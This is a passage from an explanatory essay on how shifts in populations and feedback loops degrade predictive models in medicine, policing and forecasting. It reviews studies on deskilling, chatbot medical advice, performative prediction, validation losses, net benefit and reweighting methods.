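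Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

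| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | Without it again |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poland, experienced (19) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (in the same months) |
| Norway, experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (after its removal) |
| Norway, inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (after its removal) |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After its removal, neither group did significantly better or worse than at the start. Three of the six experienced doctors found polyps more often than before, and three found them less often.

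Pedersen and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two studies. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other patients during the months when their unaided detection fell, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. A loss of attention might therefore be temporary. The Norwegian study also has weaknesses. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase, and all the doctors gained experience during the study, which could have masked a loss of skill.

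If the Polish effect is real, earlier trials of the software may also have exaggerated its benefit. A co-author of the Polish study told Healthcare in Europe that doctors in the comparison groups of those trials may have performed worse than usual because they were regularly using the software on other patients.

### Members of the public who ask a chatbot

The chatbot study in which volunteers did worse than chatbots working alone was a randomised experiment on $h$. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written medical scenarios and asked them to name possible conditions and decide what care to seek. Some used one of three chatbots, and the rest used whatever they normally would at home, usually a web search or their own knowledge.

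Poor prompts explain only part of the gap between the chatbots' 95% and the volunteers' 35%. In conversations with volunteers, the chatbots named a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, depending on the chatbot. So more than half of the gap arose after the chatbot replied, because people often left a correct suggestion out of their answers.

This is partly understandable, because the chatbots named an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only 34% of them relevant, and volunteers without medical training had to choose among them. Of the conditions the volunteers finally listed, 39% were relevant, only slightly more than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random.

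Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations. In 16, the volunteer's first message left out necessary information, and in seven of those the volunteer mentioned further symptoms later. The chatbots made mistakes too. Two volunteers described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

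In this experiment, using a chatbot made people worse at identifying what might be wrong. The comparison group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. But the groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, which was the most important decision.

The volunteers weren't ill, and someone with a real headache could answer follow-up questions that a written scenario doesn't cover. When the team replaced the volunteers with chatbots playing patients, the simulated patients did better than the volunteers, and their results only weakly predicted how people would do. A developer who wants to know $h$ therefore has to test the system with people. The chatbots tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are outdated, so this finding about testing methods is probably more useful than the percentages.

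### When a prediction prevents what it predicts

Suppose a model correctly predicts that certain hospital patients have a 30% risk of deteriorating without treatment, and doctors treat everyone whose risk is above 20%. The treatment halves the risk, so only 15% of these patients deteriorate. This is a useful *self-defeating prediction*, because doctors used it to prevent half of the bad outcomes that would otherwise have occurred.

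When the hospital retrains the model, it uses new records in which patients like these deteriorate 15% of the time. The new version therefore predicts 15%, and doctors stop treating them. Their risk goes back to 30%. The next version, fitted to records from this period, predicts 30% again, and doctors resume treatment. If the hospital always retrains only on the latest records, these patients will get treatment under every other version.

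Adding treatment to the model's inputs doesn't automatically solve this. Doctors treated every patient of this kind while the first version was in use, so the records from that period include no similar untreated patients for comparison.

Even without retraining, a model that helps patients can appear to perform badly. Suppose half of the hospital's patients have a 30% risk and half have a 10% risk, and the model identifies the two groups perfectly. Before anyone acts on the predictions, the AUC is 0.66. Once treatment has cut the higher risk to 15%, the AUC is 0.56, and the model seems to overestimate that group's risk by a factor of two, even though 75 fewer patients per 1,000 deteriorate. Someone who saw only the AUC and calibration might switch the model off.

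Testing a model silently, as Dutta and colleagues did with Epic's sepsis model, avoids this problem because nobody acts on its predictions. But a silent test can't show how staff will respond to the alerts, or whether patients will benefit.

In 2023, Vaid and colleagues simulated these effects with intensive-care records from hospitals in New York and Boston. They let simulated doctors act on a model's predictions, changed some of the outcomes accordingly, and retrained the model on the altered records. The retrained model had lower specificity, meaning it wrongly flagged more of the patients who would have been fine.

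The likely reason is that the altered records included patients who looked dangerously ill but recovered because of an alert. The model therefore learned to underestimate how serious those warning signs were. To catch as many of the remaining cases as before, it had to flag more people.

Vaid and colleagues also found that using one model could make another less accurate. If doctors act on a model's alert for kidney injury, they may also change which patients die, so a mortality model trained on later records learns from altered outcomes. The size of these effects depends on how often doctors follow alerts and how well the treatment works. The researchers had to assume values for both, so their results are evidence that these effects could happen but don't measure how often they do.

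### When a prediction makes itself come true

A *self-fulfilling prediction* leads people to act in a way that produces the predicted outcome. In a 2025 paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues give the example of radiotherapy for patients with advanced cancer. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so a model will predict poor survival for them. Doctors may then withhold radiotherapy to spare them the burden of treatment. But fast-growing tumours often respond well to radiation, so these may be the patients who would have benefited most.

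In an example with invented figures, 100 patients have fast-growing tumours, 100 have slow-growing ones, and all of them get radiotherapy at first.

| | Fast-growing tumours | Slow-growing tumours | AUC for survival |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Survive a year, everyone treated | 40% | 70% | 0.65 |
| Survive a year, only patients above 50% treated | 10% | 70% | 0.81 |

A model fitted to the original records predicts 40% survival for one group of patients and 70% for the other. When doctors stop treating patients whose predicted survival is below 50%, 30 more people die, but the AUC rises from 0.65 to 0.81. The model now separates survivors from non-survivors better because withholding treatment has widened the gap in survival between the two groups.

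A calibration check would at least reveal a problem, since the model predicts 40% survival and only 10% of these patients survive. But the usual response to poor calibration is to refit the model. The refitted model predicts 10%, which is correct as long as nobody treats these patients, and it scores well on both calibration and AUC. The new records contain no evidence that 40% of the patients could have survived with treatment.

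Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result that sounds paradoxical at first. If a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it hasn't improved anyone's outcome. The argument takes one line. For patients with inputs $x$, good calibration in both periods means

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{before}}[y \mid x] = f(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{after}}[y \mid x],$$

so the average outcome for each kind of patient is the same as it was. (This requires the predictions to be right for every kind of patient, not just on average.) The model might still save money or spare people unnecessary treatment. But a hospital that introduced it to prevent deaths should be worried, not reassured, if its calibration never changes.

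These mathematical results, illustrated with a hypothetical example, show that a model can have a good AUC after launch and still cause serious harm. They don't show how often real models harm patients in this way.

### Patrols that create their own data

In these medical examples, the hospital at least recorded what happened to every patient. Police mostly record crimes that someone reports or an officer sees. If software determines where officers go, it also influences which crimes enter the data for its next prediction.

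Ensign, Friedler and colleagues modelled this process mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) and proved that such a system can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rates.

Suppose a day of patrols would uncover 12 crimes if all the officers went to neighbourhood A, and 10 if they all went to B. The police department divides its officers according to each neighbourhood's share of all past records. A's share starts at 60%, although matching patrols to crime would send only 54.5% of officers there. The officers then uncover $0.6 \times 12 = 7.2$ crimes in A and $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ in B, so 64% of the new records come from A. These records raise A's share of patrols, which raises its share of the next day's records. Over time, nearly all the officers end up in A, although it has only 20% more crime than B.

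Ensign and colleagues found that crime reports from residents reduce the runaway feedback but don't eliminate it. The reports help because people can call the police whether or not officers are nearby. Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data before it enters the software, so that a crime counts for less if officers found it in a place they patrol heavily. A department could do this without changing the software.

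| What the department counts | Share of patrols that A ends up with |
| --- | --- |
| Crimes that officers discover | Nearly 100% |
| Those crimes, plus daily reports from residents (6 in A, 5 in B) | 59% |
| Crimes that officers discover, divided by the number of patrols | 54.5% |

Neither Kristian Lum and William Isaac's study nor Ensign and colleagues' proof measured what happened to arrests in a city that used the software. Lum and Isaac ran a simulation using old police records from Oakland. In a real city, officers may ignore the software's suggestions, as Kentucky's judges often did, and a department may have other reasons to spread its patrols. Other writers have sometimes treated the loop as an established fact about real cities. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019), for example, says that Lum and Isaac showed that PredPol, a commercial policing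 program, reinforces existing inequities by directing police to predominantly Black neighbourhoods.

The same mechanism can occur outside policing. Suresh and Guttag describe a company that counts errors by factory workers but watches one site more closely than the others. It finds more errors there, concludes that the workers are worse, and watches them even more closely.

### Performative prediction

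Perdomo and colleagues gave these loops a common mathematical description in *Performative Prediction* (2020). In the usual account, a model with parameters $\theta$ (its internal numbers) faces a fixed distribution of people. In theirs, the distribution depends on the model in use, so they write it as $D(\theta)$. The model's *performative risk* is its average loss on the people as they are once it is in use:

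$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}[\ell(z; \theta)].$$

Here $z$ is a case, meaning its inputs and outcome together. The parameters appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the people. A developer who retrains on the latest data adjusts only the predictions and treats the people as given:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}[\ell(z; \theta)].$$

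A model is *performatively stable* if retraining leaves it unchanged. It is then the best model for the population that its use produces.

For example, suppose a city publishes a forecast of attendance at a festival, and people are more likely to go if they expect a crowd. Average attendance is 10,000 plus half the published forecast. If the city forecasts 10,000, about 15,000 people come. It retrains and forecasts 15,000, and about 17,500 come. The next two forecasts are 17,500 and 18,750. Each retraining halves the distance to 20,000, where the forecast is correct because $10{,}000 + 0.5 \times 20{,}000 = 20{,}000$.

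If people responded more strongly to the forecast, retraining wouldn't converge. Suppose attendance is 10 plus 1.2 times the forecast. Starting from 10, the forecasts rise to 22, then 36.4, and keep growing until everyone in the city attends.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

The number $\varepsilon$ limits how far the population can move for a given change in the model's parameters. $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the data or parameters change. In the festival example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. If the loss is half the squared error, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 1, so the condition holds. With the stronger response, $\varepsilon$ is 1.2 and the condition fails.

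*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the guarantee disappears if any of its assumptions fails. Even when they all hold, the model reaches the stable point only in the limit, so developers stop once the updates become small enough.

The hospital that alternates between treating and not treating its patients shows how the guarantee can fail. When the predicted risk moves from just below 20% to just above it, the true risk drops from 30% to 15%. No finite $\varepsilon$ allows for such a jump. No prediction is stable either, because any prediction of 20% or less leads to a true risk of 30%, and any higher prediction leads to one of 15%.

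The guarantee also doesn't cover most neural networks, whose loss is not convex (bowl-shaped) in their parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) therefore treats the population as depending on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This is also more realistic, since festival-goers see the forecast and not the parameters.

A stable model doesn't necessarily have the lowest performative risk. Suppose that larger festival crowds are harder to predict, and the variance of attendance is twice the forecast. Retraining still leads to a forecast of 20, where the average squared error is 40. A forecast of 16 would bring an average attendance of 18 and reduce the average squared error to $2^2 + 32 = 36$. So the city could reduce its error by publishing a forecast it knows to be too low. Perdomo and colleagues show that under some conditions a stable model comes close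 to the lowest performative risk. Minimising that risk directly is usually harder, because the risk may not be bowl-shaped even when the loss is.

But low performative risk isn't always good. In the radiotherapy example, the average squared error is 0.225 when everyone gets treatment and the model predicts 40% and 70%. When doctors withhold treatment and the model predicts 10% and 70%, the error falls to 0.15. The second model is stable, and its performative risk is lower only because withholding treatment makes deaths easier to predict.

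Perdomo and colleagues compare models that are all in use, so their framework can't represent the effect of using a model instead of none. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) adds that comparison and considers a model that predicts what would happen if nobody used it. For the hospital's high-risk patients, that prediction is 30% whether or not doctors are currently treating them.

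Such a model doesn't minimise performative risk, because treatment makes its predictions too high. But under the paper's assumptions it is stable, so retraining wouldn't end the treatment. The hospital would need to know what happens to similar patients when nobody uses the model, which it can learn only from records made before the launch or from patients whose predictions doctors don't see.

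## How often shifts degrade models, and how often that harms people

A model can lose accuracy without hurting anyone. The reverse can also happen, as in the radiotherapy example, where 30 more patients died while the AUC rose. Asking how often shifts harm people therefore involves four questions:

- How often do the people a model serves differ from its training sample?
- How often do its predictions get worse?
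- How often do worse predictions lead to worse decisions?
- How often do those decisions harm someone?

Researchers have published thousands of tests of medical models that bear on the first two. There is much less evidence about decisions, and the rate of harm is unknown.

### How often the population differs

A model's training data will almost certainly differ in some way from the data it is used on. *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) compared insurance records from April to December 2019 with records from the same months of 2020, and found 781 recorded features, such as office visits and chemotherapy, that had become more or less common. The pandemic made 2020 an unusual year, but records differ at least slightly between any two years.

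The best figures on how often patients differ enough from a model's training data to concern a doctor come from a registry at Tufts Medical Center in Boston, which lists 1,382 models for cardiovascular disease. *External Validations of Cardiovascular Clinical Prediction Models* (Wessler, Nelson and colleagues, 2021) covers 2,030 published external validations of these models. For 1,702 of them, clinicians judged how closely the test patients resembled the patients the model was built on, based on where researchers had recruited the patients, who was eligible, which treatments they received, and when.

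The clinicians rated 7% of the test populations as closely related to the original one, 51% as related and 42% as distantly related. Two populations could be distantly related if, for example, doctors treated the original heart-attack patients with clot-dissolving drugs but opened the later patients' arteries with a balloon.

Researchers often test a model on whatever data they can get, while a hospital might look for a model built on patients like its own. So the 42% figure describes published tests, and the share of models in use that serve a distantly related population is unknown.

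### How often accuracy falls in a new place

*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 86 published algorithms, of which 70 (81%) scored lower when tested on outside data. The drop was at least 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 for 42 of the 86 (49%), and at least 0.10 for 21 (24%). None of the study characteristics examined was associated with the size of the drop.

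Kelly, Judge and colleagues (2022), in *Radiology artificial intelligence*, found 77 studies that allowed a similar comparison. Performance fell by 6% on average, with results ranging from a 4% gain to a 44% loss. In 60 of the 77 studies, the loss was 10% or less. The two reviews cover overlapping years and probably share many studies, so they don't independently confirm each other.

The cardiovascular models had a median AUC of 0.77 on their original data and 0.73 in external validation. AUC fell in 795 (69%) of the 1,147 validations that appear to have had an original AUC for comparison. Wessler and colleagues report 81%, but this seems to be a mistake, because they count 1,333 validations as showing a drop, more than appear to have had an original AUC. At least a quarter of the validations showed an improvement, which also fits 69% better than 81%.

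Percentages from different reviews can be hard to compare. Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, Wessler and colleagues measure a loss as a share of the distance above 0.5:

$$\text{change} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{new}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{original}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{original}} - 0.5}.$$

A fall from 0.90 to 0.85 is a loss of about 6% of the score but 12.5% on this scale, so the median loss of 11% for the cardiovascular models may be no worse than the 6% average in radiology. The cardiovascular models had a median loss of 4% for closely related populations, 9% for related ones and 17% for distantly related ones.

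The averages are a poor guide to how a model will perform at any one hospital. In 94 validations of one version of EuroSCORE, which predicts death after heart surgery, the AUC ranged from 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.90.

Newer reviews of narrower topics also mostly find drops in performance. In *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, the median AUC was 0.81 for 40 internally validated models and 0.75 for 10 externally validated ones. *Application of artificial intelligence and psychosocial functioning in psychosis* found only four studies with external validation, and performance fell in all four. In one, accuracy fell by 2.3%, and in another it fell from 78.9% to 59.3%.

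*Prognostic Prediction Models for Ulcerative Colitis* is an exception, reporting a pooled AUC of 0.83 in internal validation and 0.87 in external validation. But only 6 of its 30 studies did both kinds of validation, so the two averages mostly describe different models.

The type of data may matter too. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy held up at a hospital in Jammu, India, and a voice model whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78 on groups of speakers left out of its training data.

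### How much of the drop comes from the new population

If nothing changed between two samples, chance alone would make the second score lower about half the time, so 81% and 69% should be compared with 50%, not zero. Chance matters a good deal because many external validations are small. In Wessler and colleagues' review, the median validation had 861 patients, and the median number with the outcome was 68. With a sample like that, an AUC of 0.75 has a margin of error of about 0.07, which is larger than the typical drop.

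Overfitting can raise the share well above half without any change in the population. Developers may report a score from the same records they used to fit the model, or try several models and publish the best. Either way, the original score is too high and would probably fall even on new patients from the same hospital. *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)* (Venema, Wessler and colleagues, 2021) found that models were worse at ranking patients when they came from studies with a high risk of bias, meaning serious flaws in design or analysis.

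Developers who test their own models also tend to get better results. In the cardiovascular review, the loss was about 10 percentage points smaller when the original article included the external validation than when unconnected researchers did it later. After adjustment for other differences, the gap was 5.5 points and could have been due to chance. *Machine Learning for Intraoperative Bleeding Prediction in Patients Undergoing Surgery* describes a model with an AUC of 0.85 in internal validation and 0.80 in its developers' external validation. When another team tested the model at hospitals in several countries, its AUC was 0.63.

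The new patients may also be harder to rank by risk. In *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models* (2022), Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues, including several members of the Tufts team, tested 104 models on records from past clinical trials. This gave them 158 pairs of a model and a trial. Trials usually admit a narrow range of patients, and people with similar risks are harder to rank.

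The median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. To see how much of this was due to the narrower range of patients, the team calculated the AUC each model would have had in the trial if all its predicted risks had been correct. By this measure, the narrower range accounted for about half of the loss. For models of acute coronary syndrome (heart attacks and unstable angina), it accounted for nearly all of the loss. Their median AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.70, and correct predictions would have given only 0.71.

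A narrower range of patients is a covariate shift, so this half of the loss comes from the new population, but it doesn't mean the models were wrong about anyone. The other half combines overfitting with real changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and the study can't separate the two.

The median loss in these tests was 49%, compared with 11% in the published ones, on the scale that starts at 0.5. The narrow trials explain part of this difference, and the two studies also covered different sets of models. Another possible reason is that researchers are less likely to publish disappointing tests. Kelly and colleagues suspect publication bias in radiology because so many of the reported drops were small. Yu and colleagues advise caution when an algorithm does better on external data, since information may have leaked between the datasets. Publication may sometimes favor poor results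 instead, because the failure of a widely used product, such as Epic's sepsis model, attracts attention.

Most models have no external validation. This was true of 58% of the cardiovascular models in the Tufts registry and about 69% of the 535 radiology studies that Kelly and colleagues reviewed. According to Marconi and Cabitza (2025), fewer than 4% of machine-learning studies in leading medical informatics journals include external validation. The untested cardiovascular models were developed on smaller samples, with a median of 1,227 patients compared with 2,130 for the tested ones, so they may be more overfitted. When researchers do test models, they often use the same few datasets. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) found that studies relied too much on these datasets, and that models generally performed worse on external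 data.

For all these reasons, 81% of published radiology algorithms can't be read as 81% of the algorithms in hospitals. The second figure is unknown.

### How often accuracy falls over time

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) applied four standard types of model to 32 datasets and observed degradation over time in 91% of the 128 model-dataset pairs. The figure is widely quoted, and online it has turned into a claim that 91% of all machine-learning models degrade.

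In each simulated deployment, the team trained a model on one year of data and tested it some time later. They divided its mean squared error at the later date by its error at the time of training:

$$E_{\text{rel}}(dT) = \frac{\text{MSE}(t_0 + dT)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)}.$$

Here $t_0$ is the date of training and $dT$ is the model's age. A value of 2 means that the squared error has doubled.

The 128 pairs are far from a random sample of models. Fifteen of the datasets record flight delays at US airports and 11 record share prices, so two industries supply 26 of the 32 datasets. Delays at different airports tend to rise together, as do share prices, and four models fitted to the same data aren't independent either. For share prices, squared error can grow just because the price has grown. The 91% also includes everything from gradual decline to sudden failure.

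Vela and colleagues chose datasets without abrupt changes, so models that face a pandemic or new record-keeping software could do worse than the ones they tested. The type of model also mattered. On one dataset, a neural network began to fail after a year, while a simple regression stayed accurate.

A more basic problem is that the ratio compares a model only with its own past performance. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle point out in *Tracking Adaptation Time* that accuracy may decline because the data have become harder to predict. In that case, a new model would also do badly, and retraining wouldn't help.

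Ji and colleagues avoid this problem by testing two models on the same new data, one fitted to the previous year's data and the other to the current year's. They count a shift only if the newer model's AUC is higher by more than 0.01 and the difference is statistically significant. They applied this test to 242 outcomes, including diagnoses, laboratory results and procedures, for the years up to 2020.

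Of 1,010 combinations of an outcome and a year, 98 (9.7%) showed a shift. Of these, 62 were in 2020, the first year of the pandemic. Laboratory results made up 32 of the other 36, and some of those shifts came from changes in how the results were recorded. For example, laboratories moved to a different formula for kidney function, and the data stored the new results under a different code.

A simple before-and-after comparison flagged 72 combinations, but only 37 of them were among the 98. It missed colonoscopy in 2020, when the share of people having one fell from 1.2% to 0.8%, because the 2019 model had a higher AUC in 2020 than in 2019. A model fitted to 2020 data did much better still.

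Ji and colleagues also searched for groups of patients for whom the older model was worse, and found one in 93.0% of the combinations. The search could use the outcome to define the group, which makes this result less alarming. For example, a group might be people aged 45 to 50 who are later diagnosed with cancer, and a clinic can't know in advance who belongs to it. The result is still a reason not to rely on the overall AUC alone.

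The 9.7% and 91% figures are compatible because the first covers noticeable losses of ranking ability in one-year-old health models, while the second covers declines of any size in models that may be older. The 9.7% figure is probably too low for the many hospitals that keep a model for longer than a year. It also leaves out calibration, which often fails first.

Decline seems to be common over longer periods. *Emerging algorithmic bias* followed three models from 2014 to 2023 that predict death, readmission and pneumonia after surgery, and both accuracy and calibration got worse in all three. *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction* found strong evidence that all the models it tested declined. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* used intensive-care records from 2010 to 2020. In the last fifth of that period, its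 model ranked patients about as well as before but predicted too many deaths.

Much of the evidence outside medicine comes from benchmarks, whose builders choose which datasets to include. *TabReD* (2024), a collection of industry datasets, uses disagreement among several neural networks as a rough measure of shift. Shift and error rose together on the home-insurance and housing data. Predictions on the loan-default data seemed to improve as the data shifted, perhaps because the outcome had become less noisy. Accuracy on the cooking-time data fell at particular times of day.

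Language models also do worse on text from years other than those they were trained on. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) reports that performance fell roughly linearly with the number of years between the training text and the test text, in every task tested. Models trained on text from a single month did best on that month, and relatively well on the same month in other years. The models were small by current standards, so the size of the decline doesn't carry over to today's chatbots. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) notes that most previous studies had used a single later test period, which can't show whether a model deteriorates over time.

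### When worse predictions lead to worse decisions

Whether a less accurate model is still worth using depends on what people would do without it. Suppose a drug prevents heart attacks. A doctor who gives it to everyone with a risk above 10% is in effect willing to treat nine people unnecessarily to reach one who needs it. At a threshold of 5%, the doctor accepts 19 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one, and at 20%, only four.

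*Net benefit* uses this exchange rate to combine the two kinds of result in one number. *Development and Temporal Validation of Machine Learning Models for Hyponatremia Risk* gives the standard formula:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N} \times \frac{p_t}{1 - p_t}.$$

$TP$ is the number of patients above the threshold $p_t$ who need treatment, $FP$ is the number above it who don't, and $N$ is the total number of patients. A *decision curve* plots net benefit across a range of thresholds. Researchers compare the model's curve with the curves for two policies that need no model: treating everyone and treating no one.

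A hypothetical model makes predictions that are too extreme. Patients with a predicted risk below 5% have a true risk of about 7%, and those with a predicted risk above 20% have a true risk of 18%.

| Threshold | Patients treated (who need it) | Net benefit per 1,000, using the model | Treating everyone | Treating no one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 700 (80) | 47.4 | 52.6 | 0 |
| 10% | 300 (50) | 22.2 | 0 | 0 |
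| 20% | 100 (18) | −2.5 | −125 | 0 |

At a 5% threshold, using the model spares 280 people an unnecessary drug but leaves 20 who need it untreated. Each missed patient counts as much as 19 unnecessary treatments, so the doctor would do better to treat everyone. At 20%, the doctor would do better to treat no one. The model is useful at 10%, the average risk, because neither treating everyone nor treating no one has any net benefit there, so even a mediocre model can beat both.

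Gulati and colleagues found the same pattern in 132 of their tests. They call a model harmful at a given threshold if its net benefit is lower than that of the better simple policy. This table shows how often that happened, first for the original models and then after three kinds of update:

| Version of the model | Threshold at half the average risk | At the average risk | At twice the average risk | Anywhere in that range |
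| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 55% | 8% | 44% | 91% |
| Baseline risk adjusted | 49% | 0% | 40% | 73% |
| Baseline and spread of predictions adjusted | 19% | 0% | 20% | 53% |
| All coefficients refitted | 17% | 0% | 22% | 48% |

The 91% figure overstates the problem because it counts any model that does worse than a simple policy at any threshold in the range, even one no doctor would use. Gulati and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too pessimistic. The figures for a single threshold are more informative. If the decision is a close call for a typical patient, 8% of the models would make decisions worse. The share is about half when doctors would normally treat everyone or no one and want the model to pick out exceptions.

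Adjusting the baseline and the spread removed most of the harm at each of the three thresholds. The team fitted these adjustments to the trial patients and seems to have tested them on the same people, which would make the adjustments look somewhat better than they are. The team could match only 104 of the 674 candidate models to a trial. The rest often couldn't be matched because the trial hadn't recorded the necessary inputs. The trials were old and the models date from 2015 or earlier, so the exact percentages may not apply to newer models.

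*Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* describes one such repair. A formula for predicting high blood pressure from the Framingham study in Massachusetts ranked people in Norway's HUNT study about as well as newly built models did. But it overestimated risk, and its net benefit was negative at higher thresholds. After a simple recalibration, its decision curve was close to that of the best new model.

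Researchers often don't update a model after finding that it performs poorly. In *Research inefficiencies in external validation studies*, Ban, Abel and colleagues (2024) found 40 studies validating a Framingham formula for coronary heart disease. In 27 of them, the researchers concluded that the formula performed poorly but did not update it. Researchers updated the formula after finding poor performance in only four studies. Seventeen of the 40 reported no measure of calibration, so readers couldn't tell whether a simple adjustment would have been enough.

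### How often someone is harmed

Gulati and colleagues' tests injured no one, because no doctor used the models to treat the trial patients. A negative net benefit means that following the model would be worse than ignoring it, given how the threshold weighs missed patients against unnecessary treatment, but doctors may not follow the model.

Few studies measure patients' health. Kelly and colleagues found that none of the 535 radiology studies had outcomes data. Wessler and colleagues write that researchers seldom test whether a cardiovascular model improves decisions or health before doctors start using it. The studies of Epic's sepsis model also didn't measure patients' health.

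A large loss of accuracy can seriously harm few people, as an invented example shows. Software reads 10,000 mammograms at a new hospital, 100 of which show cancer. It finds 80 of the cancers, compared with 90 of every 100 at the hospital that developed it. A radiologist also reads every image and catches seven of the 10 additional missed cancers. For one of the other three patients, the delay makes the cancer harder to treat. The 10-point fall in sensitivity therefore seriously harms one person in 10,000. If the software read the images alone, all 10 patients would be diagnosed late, and about three would be seriously harmed.

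The harm depends heavily on how people use the software. It also depends on the alternative. Software that misses some disease may still miss less than specialists do, as Google's eye-screening model did in Thailand.

Public records of AI incidents, US medical device recalls, and adverse events reported to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can't supply a rate of harm, because they don't include how many times people used each system without a problem. The number of entries that resulted from a population mismatch is also unknown.

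These records probably miss most harm of this kind. In the mammogram example, the software misses 20 cancers at the new hospital, 10 of them because of the mismatch. Nobody can tell which 10, because each one looks like an ordinary missed cancer. The hospital could discover the problem only by comparing its overall miss rate with the developer's, and it may not know either figure. People usually file adverse-event reports when they suspect that a device contributed to a particular injury. Incident databases rely largely on news coverage, which favours dramatic failures and well-known companies.

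The records can also give the wrong cause. A hospital might record a missed cancer as the radiologist's mistake when the radiologist had trusted a model's wrong score. An incident report might attribute a failure to unrepresentative training data when the cause was a biased outcome variable, as in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example. Recalls don't reliably indicate harm either, since a company can recall a product before it hurts anyone, or leave a harmful one on the market because nobody has noticed the harm.

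To identify the people affected by the old kidney formula, hospitals could recalculate past results without the racial multiplier. This isn't possible for most models, because nobody knows what the correct prediction would have been or what the doctor would have done with it. To estimate the rate of harm, researchers would have to compare patients' health in places that use a model with patients' health in similar places that don't. Wessler and colleagues suggest doing this with a trial that randomly assigns whole groups of patients, such as everyone at a given clinic. To attribute any harm to a mismatch, researchers would also have to measure how well the model predicts at each clinic.

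## Detecting a mismatch and correcting for it

A clinic can estimate how well a model will work for its patients before anyone acts on the model's output. At first it usually has its patients' records but no outcomes to compare with the predictions, so it has to use outcomes from the site where the developers built the model.

### Before use

If the two places differ only in their mix of patients, the clinic can reweight the model's errors on the developers' records to match its own mix. But the developers may not know every outcome either. A lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, and a hospital learns what is in someone's blood only if a doctor orders the test. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

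Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, correct for both problems together. In an invented example, the developers' hospital has 800 younger patients and 200 older ones. Its doctors tested half of the younger patients and a quarter of the older ones, and the test reveals the outcome. The new hospital has equal numbers of younger and older patients.

| | Younger | Older | Average error |
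| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with a known outcome | 400 | 50 | |
| Model's errors among them | 40 (10%) | 15 (30%) | 12.2% |
| Weight that makes them represent the first hospital | 2 | 4 | 14% |
| Weight that makes them represent the new hospital | 1.25 | 10 | 20% |

Each older patient with a known outcome stands for four older patients at the first hospital. Older patients are also 2.5 times as common at the new one, so the weight is 10. In symbols, with $D = 1$ if the outcome is known and 0 if it isn't, and $c(x)$ for the chance that it is known for a patient with inputs $x$,

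$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell] = \mathbb{E}_P\!\left[\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \cdot \frac{D}{c(x)} \cdot \ell(f(x),y)\right].$$

Half of the final estimate now depends on 50 people. To make the estimate less noisy, Ulichney and Coston fit a second model that predicts the first model's error for each kind of patient, and average those predictions over the new hospital's patients. They use the weights only to correct what the second model gets wrong. The remaining bias then depends on the product of the errors in the weights and the second model, so if each is off by 10%, the result is off by around 1%.

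The researchers tested their method on intensive-care records from several US hospitals. They trained a model at a hospital with typical patients and estimated its error at three hospitals with unusual age or racial mixes. When they simulated the outcomes, and so knew the true error, their method had the least bias at all three. With real outcomes, the error measured at the first hospital was significantly lower than their estimate in three of 12 comparisons. Two of the three involved BNP, a protein that rises when the heart is under strain. But many patients never had the test, so the true error is unknown, and the real data show only that the methods disagree.

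The method makes four assumptions:

- Whether a patient got the test depends only on recorded information. This fails if doctors tested people who looked unwell in a way nobody wrote down.
- There is no concept shift between the two places.
- Every kind of patient had some chance of getting the test.
- The developers' records include every kind of patient the new hospital sees.

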